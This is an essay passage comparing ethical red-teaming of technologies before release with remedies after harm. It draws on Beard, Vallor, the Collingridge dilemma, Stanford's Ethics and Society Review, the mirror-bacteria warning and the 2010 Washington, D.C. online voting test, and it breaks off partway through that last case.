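# Ethical red-teaming of new technologies before release, compared with remedies after harm

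## The proposal and the terms it uses

Ethical red-teaming means appointing people to attack a new technology on moral and social grounds before its release. Release means making the technology available to anyone outside the organisation that built it. The method comes from computer security, where companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it. An ethical red team looks for harm to people and society, and may also ask whether the organisation should build the technology at all. The more common approach, called remedial governance, is to release a technology first and repair harm later through recalls, lawsuits, fines and new laws.

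Matthew Beard, a moral philosopher at the Australian not-for-profit The Ethics Centre, made the complaint behind the proposal, for example, in a Guardian article, *To fix the problem of deepfakes we must treat the cause* (2019). He charged the technology industry with a "conscience of hindsight", meaning that developers feel bad after the harm but do little to look for it beforehand. Deepfakes, videos in which AI software puts one person's face on another's body, prompted the article. In the sequence Beard described, journalists report on a product, the public objects, and the developers suddenly see their mistake. Platforms then look for software that detects the fakes, and users look for a way round it. Beard thought this treated a symptom, and he wanted somebody to ask why anyone had thought deepfakes were a good idea in the first place.

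### A pre-mortem, then a red team

Beard had published an alternative a little over two months earlier. *The new rules of ethical design in tech* (2019), which he wrote for the software company Atlassian, gives design teams five things to do before launch, starting with a pre-mortem.

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has failed and works back to the causes. The psychologist Gary Klein described it for business readers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). In the usual meeting, he wrote, a manager asks what might go wrong, whereas in a pre-mortem the team has to explain what did go wrong. This change of tense makes it easier for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves during planning. Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that imagining an event as having already happened made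 people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. This result doesn't show whether a team that finds more reasons then changes its plan.

Beard turns the exercise to ethics. The team describes what would make its product an ethical failure, traces the root causes, and asks whether it can reduce the risk enough to justify carrying on. After that comes the red team. Its members should have had no part in the design, because people who are proud of a system find its flaws hard to see, whereas a new employee sometimes notices one on the first day. In paraphrase, Beard wants them to ask:

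- Where are the ethical pressure points?
- Has the team traded one value against another, and did it do so in the right way?
- What happens if the circle of users widens to people the designers never considered?
- Should the organisation have taken on this project at all?
- Is this solution the only one, and is it the best one?

Unlike ordinary quality control, ethical red-teaming includes asking whether to take on the project at all. Beard's example is the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*, which no amount of careful design would make ethical.

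Beard, however, brings in the red team "once we've built something we think is great". By then the organisation has spent most of the money, and it is rather late to ask whether it should have started the project. Klein places the pre-mortem at the beginning of a project. This is the design stage, the period before anyone builds the technology, when its makers can still change its purpose and form cheaply.

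Beard's main example of what teams miss is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch cartoon creatures. The game distracted drivers and led players into dangerous places. Its makers did not ask site owners for permission, left out many rural neighbourhoods, and let a poison-gas creature appear in the Holocaust Museum in Washington. Beard drew up this list after the release, with news reports available, so it shows that the harms were of a foreseeable kind but not whether a red team would have foreseen them.

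### Others with the same idea

The philosopher Shannon Vallor had worked out a more regular routine, and Beard takes his pre-mortem questions from her. Her *Ethical Toolkit*, a set of seven tools from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, begins with what she calls ethical risk sweeping. She models it on penetration testing, in which hired experts try at regular intervals to break into a computer system. A security team that finds no hole counts that as good news and keeps testing, and Vallor wants the search for ethical risks to work the same way.

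Her example is an imaginary maker of health wearables, Company A, which sweeps for risks at four points: the first product proposal, the prototype, the beta test, and the quality checks after shipping. Each team member has to bring some risks to every meeting, and managers note good contributions in performance reviews. At one or more of the four points, the project manager must also get outside views, perhaps from a focus group or a critic who signs a confidentiality agreement. The team writes down even trivial risks. If the team finds a "no-go" risk, the company has to abandon the project.

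Vallor adds the pre-mortem because a sweep considers risks one at a time, while many ethical disasters result from several small failures that would have done little damage separately. A second imaginary firm, the games maker Company B, looks back at a failed game and finds that its staff had foreseen each of the ethical risks at several points in development, but the creative, technical and marketing teams communicated so badly that nobody dealt with them. The story is invented, so it is no evidence of how often this happens, but it is believable. It raises a problem for the whole proposal, because finding a fault early helps only if someone with authority acts on it.

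The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar suggestion about AI at a 2019 conference in Las Vegas, as Scammell reported in *Should AI Use Red Teams?* Her examples included recruitment software that reproduces employers' sexism, and a YouTube recommendation system that could lead a teenager from an innocent question about feminism to misogynistic videos. Organisations often discover such flaws only once the system is in use, so Tufekci wanted people whose job was to think beforehand about what could go wrong. According to Verdict, she told the audience that people who do this get a reputation as spoilsports, although they want the technology to be better.

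Aza Raskin devised the infinite scroll, which keeps loading a page as the reader moves down it. His regret led him to propose, among other things, that start-ups set up a red team to name all the ways people could abuse a product. The proposal appeared in a 2022 WIRED article by Rachel Botsman. NAB Amplify's summary describes this team as independent of the board and the investors. In *From unintended to unconsidered*, a response to the same article, the designer Cennydd Bowles describes it as isolated from the usual product and leadership processes. The critic can also be a single person. The slides for JavaScript Conference's *Future Ethics* (2019) include the advice to appoint a "designated dissenter" at the critique stage, after design and before testing.

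These writers agree that a project needs a critic but disagree about how close the critic should be to the project team. Vallor has the team run the sweep itself, with occasional review by outsiders. Beard wants the critics to be colleagues from elsewhere, and Raskin wants them kept at a distance even from the people who run the company. Bowles sees some sense in using either insiders or outsiders, and he is probably right, because they fail in different ways. Insiders know the product and can change it the same week, but they are prone to what Vallor calls groupthink and the "bubble" mentality, in which people with similar lives and a shared purpose overlook the same things. Outsiders see more of what the team has stopped noticing, but they learn about the product late and have less influence over it.

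They also differ on how far the critic may go. Tufekci talks about improving a technology that she expects organisations to build. Vallor allows for abandoning a project, and Beard asks directly whether to do so. Raskin goes furthest by reversing the burden of proof. If a company cannot work out what its product will do at scale, he takes that as a reason not to release it. Applied strictly, this rule would stop many releases, including most of those that turned out well.

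### From war games to software

A red team, in its general sense, is a group that attacks a plan, product or system on behalf of those responsible for it, to find its faults early. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. The name comes from the Cold War. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using the term formally by the 1960s, in exercises where a red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations of this kind for the US government. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) quotes a definition in which members of one's own forces act as the enemy and probe the defence for weaknesses.

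Military and intelligence bodies also developed a related role, the devil's advocate, who argues against a plan without playing a particular enemy. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which began with a surprise attack on Israel, Israeli intelligence set up a unit named Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to challenge its analysts' current beliefs. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a report for the Pentagon, counts both playing the enemy and acting as devil's advocate as red-teaming. People have never fully agreed on the definition. When Micah Zenko published a book with a similarly broad one, a reviewer for NDU Press (2017) warned readers that the most common definition covers only looking at a problem from the adversary's side.

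Computer security adopted the practice of using a mock enemy. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) gives the definition used by the US standards agency NIST, which describes a group authorised to simulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation's systems. AI developers then borrowed the term and broadened its meaning. Red-teaming a model that produces text or images now often means provoking it into producing something wrong or harmful, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) explains, and need not involve an intruder.

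An ethical red team is more like a devil's advocate than a mock enemy, which weakens the comparison with security that Beard and Vallor both rely on. A security team can prove a system is vulnerable by copying a confidential file, but when an ethical red team reports that a product demeans the people it sorts, the managers can disagree. *Designing Ethical Technology Requires Systems for Anticipation and Resilience*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends internal red teams on the ground that they work as well for ethical lapses as for errors in code. The article offers no evidence for this claim, and there is reason to doubt it.

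Red teams also tend to find what they were trained to look for, even within the technical field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review in which no paper noted a cyber red team exploiting the AI component of a system. AI red teams, in turn, could test more thoroughly if they also considered the parts around the model. If specialists in breaking software overlook parts of a system, engineers told to "consider ethics" will probably overlook a good deal more.

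### Breaking a wing on purpose

Engineers have an older practice of trying to break their own products. In destructive testing, they load an object until it fails, to learn how and at what point that happens.

The Boeing 777 is a clear example of testing before release. In January 1995, engineers took the second 777 off the assembly line and put it in a computer-controlled rig that applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. The "limit load" is the greatest load the aircraft would ever meet in normal service. The rule required the structure to bear 1.5 times that load, the "ultimate load", for at least three seconds, as Dominic Gates reported in the *Seattle Times*. Boeing kept increasing the load until the wings broke at 154% of the limit load, according to its *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. That was just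 under three per cent more than the rule required.

Boeing did not have to break anything to pass the test, but doing so showed the actual margin and let the engineers check their calculations. In The Engineer's *Wing leader*, a Boeing manager similarly said that a later test to destruction, on a wing section of the 787, both measured strength and helped to verify the methods of analysis.

Engineers can learn more from a failed test than from a successful one. Gates reported that the fuselage of the 777X, a newer model, burst in a September 2019 test at 1.48 times the limit load, about one per cent short of the target. The skin had buckled under the centre of the fuselage, just behind the wing. The test wrecked the airframe, but Boeing learned which part of the structure to reinforce. An engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, called it good news that the company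 had found a problem it could fix.

Testing for social harm in the same way is difficult for two reasons. Regulators had set in advance the load that the 777's engineers had to reach, but no one has set a comparable threshold for humiliation or unfair treatment. The engineers could also do all the damage in a hangar with nobody aboard, whereas many technologies cause harm through what large numbers of people do with them. Those people aren't present during testing, so a red team has to imagine them or recruit a few.

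### Remedial governance and the Collingridge dilemma

Remedial governance is action that companies, courts and governments take after harm appears. In a recall, a company withdraws or repairs a product that customers already have. In compensation, usually through a lawsuit, the company pays the people it injured. A regulator can fine the company to punish it and warn its competitors. A government can also ban the product or a particular use of it, or pass a new law that changes the rules for anyone who might build a similar product.

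Companies can prepare for this work. The *MIT Sloan* article calls such preparation "systems for resilience", alongside "systems for anticipation", which include red teams. Systems for resilience include appeals for people harmed by automated decisions, money set aside for repairs, and "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report faults. One of the article's cases shows the usual limit of a remedy. In 2019, the recruiting company HireVue began experimenting with software that filtered job applicants by their facial movements and tone of voice. It later dropped the technology amid concern about bias, but this did not help the applicants the software had already filtered out.

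Beard does not propose the red team as a replacement for any of this. He doubts that ethical companies can regulate themselves, and he argues that the least powerful person in the room needs to be able to rely on the law. The dispute is over how much to leave to remedies after harm has occurred.

The standard argument against relying only on remedies after harm comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Evgeny Morozov quoted Collingridge when he chose this argument as his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

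Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning in steps. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. Early in its life they can change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know them, changing it is no longer practical, so one of the two conditions is always missing. Collingridge used the example of the motor car, whose design and use would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these problems, but altering the car meant altering everything that had come to depend on it. A *UCLA Law Review* article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes much of the difficulty of changing an established technology to the groups that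 form around it and benefit from its continued use.

Ethical red-teaming tries to overcome the first half of this dilemma, the shortage of knowledge at the start. It assigns people to look for harmful effects early, so that some are known while the technology is still easy to change. Remedial governance responds to harmful effects after they appear, when the technology is harder to change.

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the effects of a young technology must fail, because the people making the decisions cannot even list what might happen. He advised giving up on prediction and choosing technologies that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and can put it right at little cost. On this view, the money for an ethical red team would be better spent on monitoring and on keeping alternatives open.

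Croy objected that this advice itself depends on prediction. Being ready to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without predicting roughly how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it either. Croy concluded that prediction comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars had been, because people had lived with cars for most of a century. The sociologists of technology Genus and Stirling have since made a related point in Collingridge's defence. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, they read him as allowing that experience with similar decisions can be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even without knowledge of the particular technology.

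This seems the right basis for defending the proposal. A red team can recognise a harm that has happened before, such as a recommendation system that rewards outrage or a hiring tool that repeats the prejudice in old records, even though it cannot predict how an invention will affect society over time. Bowles remarks that product teams readily imagine millions of users when they plan server capacity, but not when they consider what those users might suffer. He concedes that a team will not spot every harm. A red team can also apply Collingridge's test by asking how hard a release would be to reverse. The developer of an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot take it back after release.

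The dilemma returns on a smaller scale inside the organisation. At the proposal stage, a red team has only a document to attack, so its objections are guesses. With a finished product, it can point to real faults, but by then the company has a launch date and a sales plan. Vallor's answer is to sweep repeatedly from the first proposal onwards. This takes more time than Beard's single attack but does not depend on guessing the right moment.

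### Three questions to keep apart

People who talk about testing a technology before release may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the others.

Engineers asked "Does it break?" when they put the 777 in a test rig, and security teams ask it of a network. The question suits experts with tools, and it has the clearest answers, particularly when someone has set the pass mark beforehand.

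*Whom does it harm?* A product can work as its designers intended and still do damage, as Pokémon Go did when it sent players into dangerous places. Technical skill alone is not enough to foresee such harm, because the people who would bear it often know things that the designers do not. Vallor illustrates this with a third invented firm, Company C, which plans an app to help young people with autism in social situations. None of its designers is autistic. When they finally consult autistic activists and care professionals, they learn that several features they expected to help all users would not, and that they had only assumed anyone wanted the app.

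The question *Should it exist?* concerns a technology's purpose, and answers to the other two questions do not settle it. When the fuselage of the 777X burst, nobody took that as a reason to stop making airliners, whereas an app that undresses women in photographs does more harm the better it works. The Ethics Centre has made this question the governing principle of its design guidance since 2018, under the phrase "ought before can". The latest version, *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), divides it into whether a system's purpose is legitimate, whether its means are ethical, and whether its burdens fall fairly.

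Organisations tend to drift away from this last question. Genus and Stirling describe this happening in "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that took up Collingridge's dilemma and set out to involve the public early. They warn that its practitioners can end up paying more attention to how to carry out a plan that powerful interests have already chosen than to whether to choose another. Similarly, a red team instructed to look only for faults in the product can do careful work without ever examining the decision to build it. Beard and Longstaff, in *Ethical by Design*, try to prevent this by making designers prove that a product should go ahead, rather than making critics prove that it should be stopped. Designers would have to show how they had honoured each principle, in terms that a reasonable outsider could understand and a third party could check.

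## Reviews made before anything is built: Stanford research grants and mirror bacteria

Beard and Longstaff wanted designers to justify a technology before building it. Since 2020, Stanford University has asked many of its AI researchers to do something similar. Under its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) receive the money only after they describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it.

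The idea for the review came out of a failed grant application. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and one of the review's founders, recalls in Stanford University's *Q&A* that the philosopher Debra Satz emailed about the rejection. She mentioned that the existing ethics boards looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society.

### What the existing boards leave out

American universities review research on people through Institutional Review Boards (IRBs). An IRB protects participants by checking, for instance, that they have consented and that their data will be safe. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs IRBs, they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, people generally take this to mean that an IRB should not review harm to society.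 Much AI research has no human participants, so many IRBs never review it.

David Magnus, a bioethicist and another of the founders, gives the example of a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the dangers to the volunteers testing the devices, so an IRB would have had little reason to object. But the team had not considered what happens when people wear the robots outside the laboratory, where privacy problems arise that no laboratory study would reveal.

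### How the review works

Researchers submit a statement, usually of a page or more, with their grant application. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applies them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, their study of the review's first year, that they added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

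HAI judges the proposals on merit first and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. The first panels included anthropologists, historians, doctors, philosophers and computer scientists. Each reader scores the proposal from 1 to 5 for how much it worries them and writes comments. Applicants receive the comments without the readers' names but never see the scores. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.

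The panel then clears some projects and requires the researchers on the others to reply. They do this by email or in a meeting with one of the chairs, sometimes over several rounds. The panel then makes its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

In one of the larger projects the panel reviewed, six faculty members planned a new generation of AI tutoring systems for schools and online courses. The panel asked whether schools would use the software to replace teachers, and whose data would go into it. The project also aimed to keep students engaged for the long term, and the panel was concerned that software trained to do this might focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. The researchers responded by committing to design the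 system for classrooms with a teacher, test it on diverse groups of students, and work with experts in educational equity.

The commitments were weaker in a project on sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that an oppressive employer could use such sensors to watch staff, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously, and then only to protect their own data. After more discussion, they agreed to explain their design's privacy features, and why these matter, in every paper they published. The panel thought this appropriate to the level of risk, though such explanations would do little to restrain an employer who had already bought the sensors.

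### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) for a reply, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those who'd had to reply to the panel. Everyone was willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a reply would do so only if required. Nearly three-quarters thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Avoiding criticism seems to have been a motive. One engineer said the team didn't want the embarrassment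 of missing an obvious harm, so they spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology", which is more or less a pre-mortem.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a more modest effect. Four named something concrete they had changed. The largest change was in an engineering project on well-being in buildings, where a strong reaction from the panel led the researchers to rethink the work around privacy. Six said their projects were at too early a stage to tell, but they expected some effect. Five reported no change. The last said the comments might have made a difference, but they came after the project had collected the data they concerned.

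The 58% figure comes from a small survey, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. A third of the projects did not answer, and the researchers who did had just received money through the process they were judging. Bernstein and colleagues add that they didn't measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied to this grant programme because it included an ethics review. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence. Four out of 16 researchers could say what they had changed, and that is probably a better guide to the review's effect than the 58%.

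The panel's written comments are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on what researchers remember or wish to report. Panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that the panel let through without asking for a reply. They suggested specific ways to reduce a risk on only six proposals, and some researchers complained about this. One researcher in medicine said the hard part was deciding how serious a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it, and that the panel had not helped with either.

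The review has since grown to cover over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research. Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. These percentages show how often people discussed each concern, and the letter has no new figures on how many projects changed as a result.

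The letter describes one case in which the review led to more than a revised statement. Researchers proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples on the ESR form that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The ESR then began work on a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. This account, like nearly all the evidence about the review, comes from the people who run it.

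The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had begun asking the board for advice outside the formal grant process, and the founders hoped to extend its work to other fields and universities. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, because a panel of professors can read 40 proposals but not 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior scholars could handle about half the proposals in a first screening, since many carry no substantial risk.

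### Whether researchers look for harm

The ESR requires everyone who applies for the grants to think about harm. Few computer scientists seem to do so without such a requirement. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten North American universities, all working on research that could lead to systems for the general public. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively, and four said they spent no time on it.

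The researchers had reason to start, because 18 of the 20 had already seen their work have unintended consequences. They mostly found out afterwards. One changed topic after reading Reddit comments on a research video. Another put a prototype online, expecting few people to try it. The public submitted over a million inputs meant to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

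Lack of time was one obstacle. Universities reward publications, and several participants saw considering unintended consequences as extra work that would slow them down. Participants also lacked a method and wanted guidelines and worked examples, yet none of them had used existing brainstorming tools such as the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts about a design's effects on people. Designers made many of these tools for product teams, so they may not suit research very well.

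Many participants also assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. Some believed that their IRB would catch any harm to society, although IRBs are not supposed to consider such harm under the Common Rule. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors' experience, while some professors thought their students were well prepared because they had taken an ethics course. Others felt that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too far from real use to matter. Nine of the 20 participants, though, had released systems to the public.

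People may also see a harm and not act on it. One participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had come to terms with this because it was "kind of why they were funding us".

These interviews show how rarely researchers try to foresee harm, but not how well they would do it. The Stanford figures are better evidence of that. Applicants had to describe the dangers of their own projects, knowing that a panel would read what they wrote, and in about three-quarters of cases two outside readers still found a risk the applicant had left out. Some applicants may have thought of the risk and judged it too small to mention. No one has checked which of the risks that either group listed later came about, so the comparison shows that outsiders think of more dangers, but not that they predict harm better.

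Asking only for a written statement achieves less than this. Most funders' rules refer to public benefit and societal needs, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. Some AI conferences have asked authors to discuss their papers' impact. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers skipped impact statements or wrote the minimum, and adds that those who did write them often stressed the benefits.

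Researchers may describe a risk candidly and still do nothing about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Every paper identified people the work might affect, but many did nothing to limit the harm. The second part of Stanford's form addresses this directly by requiring researchers to say what they will change.

Conference reviewers can also reject a paper. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Researchers have finished the work by the time reviewers see the paper, so a rejection can delay publication but cannot change the design.

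### Workshops inside Google

Companies have no grant committee that can withhold funding, and Google has tried persuasion instead. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe workshops they ran for the company's research and product teams. They argue that review boards mostly get involved late in development, and that ethics training reaches individuals who may then fail to convince their colleagues. Their workshops therefore bring the whole team together to discuss its own work. They define "moral imagination" as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that raise new options or objections. The workshops are meant to teach teams to spot ethical issues, reason about them to reach a decision, and commit to acting on it. Google held more than 50 workshops in two years, which shows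 that teams will attend but not that any product changed. Lange and colleagues make a conceptual case for the method and leave the question of whether it works to a separate study.

Discussion alone may not change products. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* Players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The game broadened the conversation, but follow-up interviews showed that power within a team and ideas about what was "in scope" affected which criticisms people were willing to raise in their ordinary work. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change a product directly, though they may help employees find colleagues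 who share their worries.

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, tested a review at an earlier point, when a company is still choosing what to build. They asked professionals to compare several ideas for AI products side by side, weighing ethical risks along with cost, technical difficulty and whether anyone would want the product. The participants were quite willing to do this and agreed on ideas with low risk and high benefit. However, it was an exercise with no product at stake. The participants also said they didn't often come up with new product ideas in their normal work, so it is unclear whether the people who would need to use the method took part.

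### The warning about mirror bacteria

Stanford's panel and Google's workshops both try to improve proposed projects. Biologists reached a more drastic conclusion about mirror bacteria, which do not exist.

Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each basic type, with proteins made of "left-handed" amino acids and DNA made of "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory. Some had begun early work toward this, out of curiosity and because they saw possible uses.

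In December 2024 *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a review of the dangers by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024). The 38 authors included specialists in synthetic biology, immunology, plant and animal physiology, ecology and biosecurity. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, count two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group. The first author, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells, as Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported, and others had also held this as a long-term ambition. Most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. A 300-page technical report sets out the analysis behind the article, and McCarty and Moorhouse summarised it for general readers in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

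The group concluded that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail against mirror bacteria, because much of immunity depends on the handedness of molecules. Many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. The group could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. It called its analysis "necessarily uncertain".

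"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" advised against building mirror bacteria because there seemed to be little to gain and no way to repair a mistake. Mirror molecules may be useful in medicine, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism. Even the most secure laboratories have accidents, and once one group had succeeded, others could repeat the work with fewer precautions or with bad intentions. No treatment or countermeasure could reach enough of the natural world to stop the spread. The usual remedies after harm, such as recalls, compensation and fines, would be useless.

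The group therefore recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. It also wanted discussion of new laws and of controls on some of the technologies that would make the work possible. The advice stands "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to build it. Raskin proposed much the same rule for start-ups.

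### Objections, and the response since 2024

One objection to a ban is that it would stop useful science. To limit this effect, Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. The difficult cases are techniques that have good uses of their own but also bring a mirror organism closer. Limits on these techniques will sometimes hold up researchers who have no intention of making such an organism. Adamala and colleagues accept that the rules would need regular review as the science advances.

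Another objection is that the danger is speculative. Some Stanford researchers raised this about ethics review in general when Bernstein and colleagues asked whether the panel should be able to reject a proposal. One engineer wanted a high bar for stopping research over what "could be". Another thought worrying outcomes made a subject more important to study. For mirror bacteria, the second point has a fairly good answer, because the *Science* paper supports research into the risks, including how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as nobody makes the organism in the process.

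The first point is harder to answer, because nobody can test the worst case without creating the bacteria that might cause it. The decision therefore has to rest on partial evidence. The argument for stopping is still strong here, because the authors expect little benefit from mirror bacteria and the possible harm is permanent. It would be much weaker for a technology that many people needed, or one whose damage could be repaired.

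Researchers might also hope to make the bacteria safe by designing them not to survive outside the laboratory. The authors rejected this idea because human error or evolution could defeat such safeguards, and another group could leave them out.

The authors presented the article as the start of a discussion and planned further meetings for 2025. Their press release, reproduced on Astrobiology.com's *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* page, lists the National University of Singapore among the hosts and invites both scrutiny of the findings and discussion of prevention. According to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research agency, the international scientific community has taken up the subject. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that many scientists were still seriously worried and that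 it might now be possible to detect mirror organisms. The *Science* authors had suggested better detection as one of the preparations in case prevention failed.

### Improving a project and stopping a field

Stanford's panel approved every proposal in its first year, while the mirror-life group told a whole field to give up one of its goals. Part of the difference comes from what they reviewed. Tutoring software and stress sensors can do harm, but their designers can change them, and a school or an employer can stop using them. Mirror bacteria are a rare exception to the Collingridge dilemma because people believe they can see the danger while it is still easy to avoid.

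The two groups also had different relationships with the people they were judging. The Stanford panel reads proposals that HAI already wants to fund, from colleagues at the same university, and its founders want it to act as a coach and treat rejection as a last resort. At least one panellist was interested in vetoing several projects. Surveyed researchers broadly supported giving the panel that power, though some interviewees were more hesitant. The panel may have approved all 41 proposals because they were harmless enough once revised, or because it found refusing awkward. The published results don't show which. The mirror-life group was judging a research aim rather than an individual colleague's grant proposal. Some of its members had shared that aim, so their advice is hard to dismiss as the fears of outsiders.

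Stanford's panel has more formal power. It can delay a grant, whereas the scientists who issued the warning in *Science* can stop only their own work and must persuade funders and governments to stop other people's. It will also be hard to tell whether the warning worked. The scientists estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so its absence in 2026 is not evidence of success. If nobody ever makes one, nobody will find out whether the danger was real.

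## Online voting systems opened to attack: Washington and Switzerland

Election officials can test an online voting system by holding a mock vote and inviting people to attack it, without affecting a real election if an attack succeeds. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, can't be tested without making them. Washington, D.C. held such a test in 2010 and Switzerland did in 2019. Both tested computer security, which is narrower than the ethical red-teaming Beard had in mind, but the possible harm was still social. In a real election, a successful attacker could change the result or reveal how people had voted.

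Remedies after harm are unusually weak in online voting, and *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) explains why by comparing it with online banking. A bank keeps a record of every transaction, so a customer can spot a fraudulent one and the bank can often reverse it. An election office can't keep such detailed records without learning how each person voted. If someone alters the votes, officials may never find out, and even if they do, they may have no way to recover the true result.

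### Washington's mock election

The Board of Elections and Ethics in Washington, D.C., wanted to let military and overseas voters return their ballots through a website in the November 2010 general election. A voter would log in with a mailed PIN, download the ballot, fill it in and upload it. The server would encrypt the ballot, and officials would later decrypt and print it on a computer with no network connection. The board published the software's source code. In late September, shortly before collecting real votes, it opened a mock election that anyone could try to break.

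Four people from the University of Michigan accepted the invitation and found a way into the system after reading the code for a few hours. The server put the name of each uploaded file into a command and ran it, so anyone could control the server by hiding further commands in the name of a ballot file. Using single instead of double quotation marks in one line of code would have prevented this. Within 48 hours of the system going live, the team had almost complete control of it.

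The team replaced every ballot already cast with one of their own and changed the software to do the same to later ballots. Despite the encryption, they could also see how nearly everyone had voted, because the server had left an unencrypted copy of each ballot in a temporary folder and its logs let them match ballots to voters. The same folder held a 937-page file of letters to real voters, with the PINs for the real election. Voting was due to start within days, too soon for officials to mail new PINs.

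The team got into the network equipment separately, using a default password from an online manual. Two webcams in the server room had no password, so the team could watch the staff and judge whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

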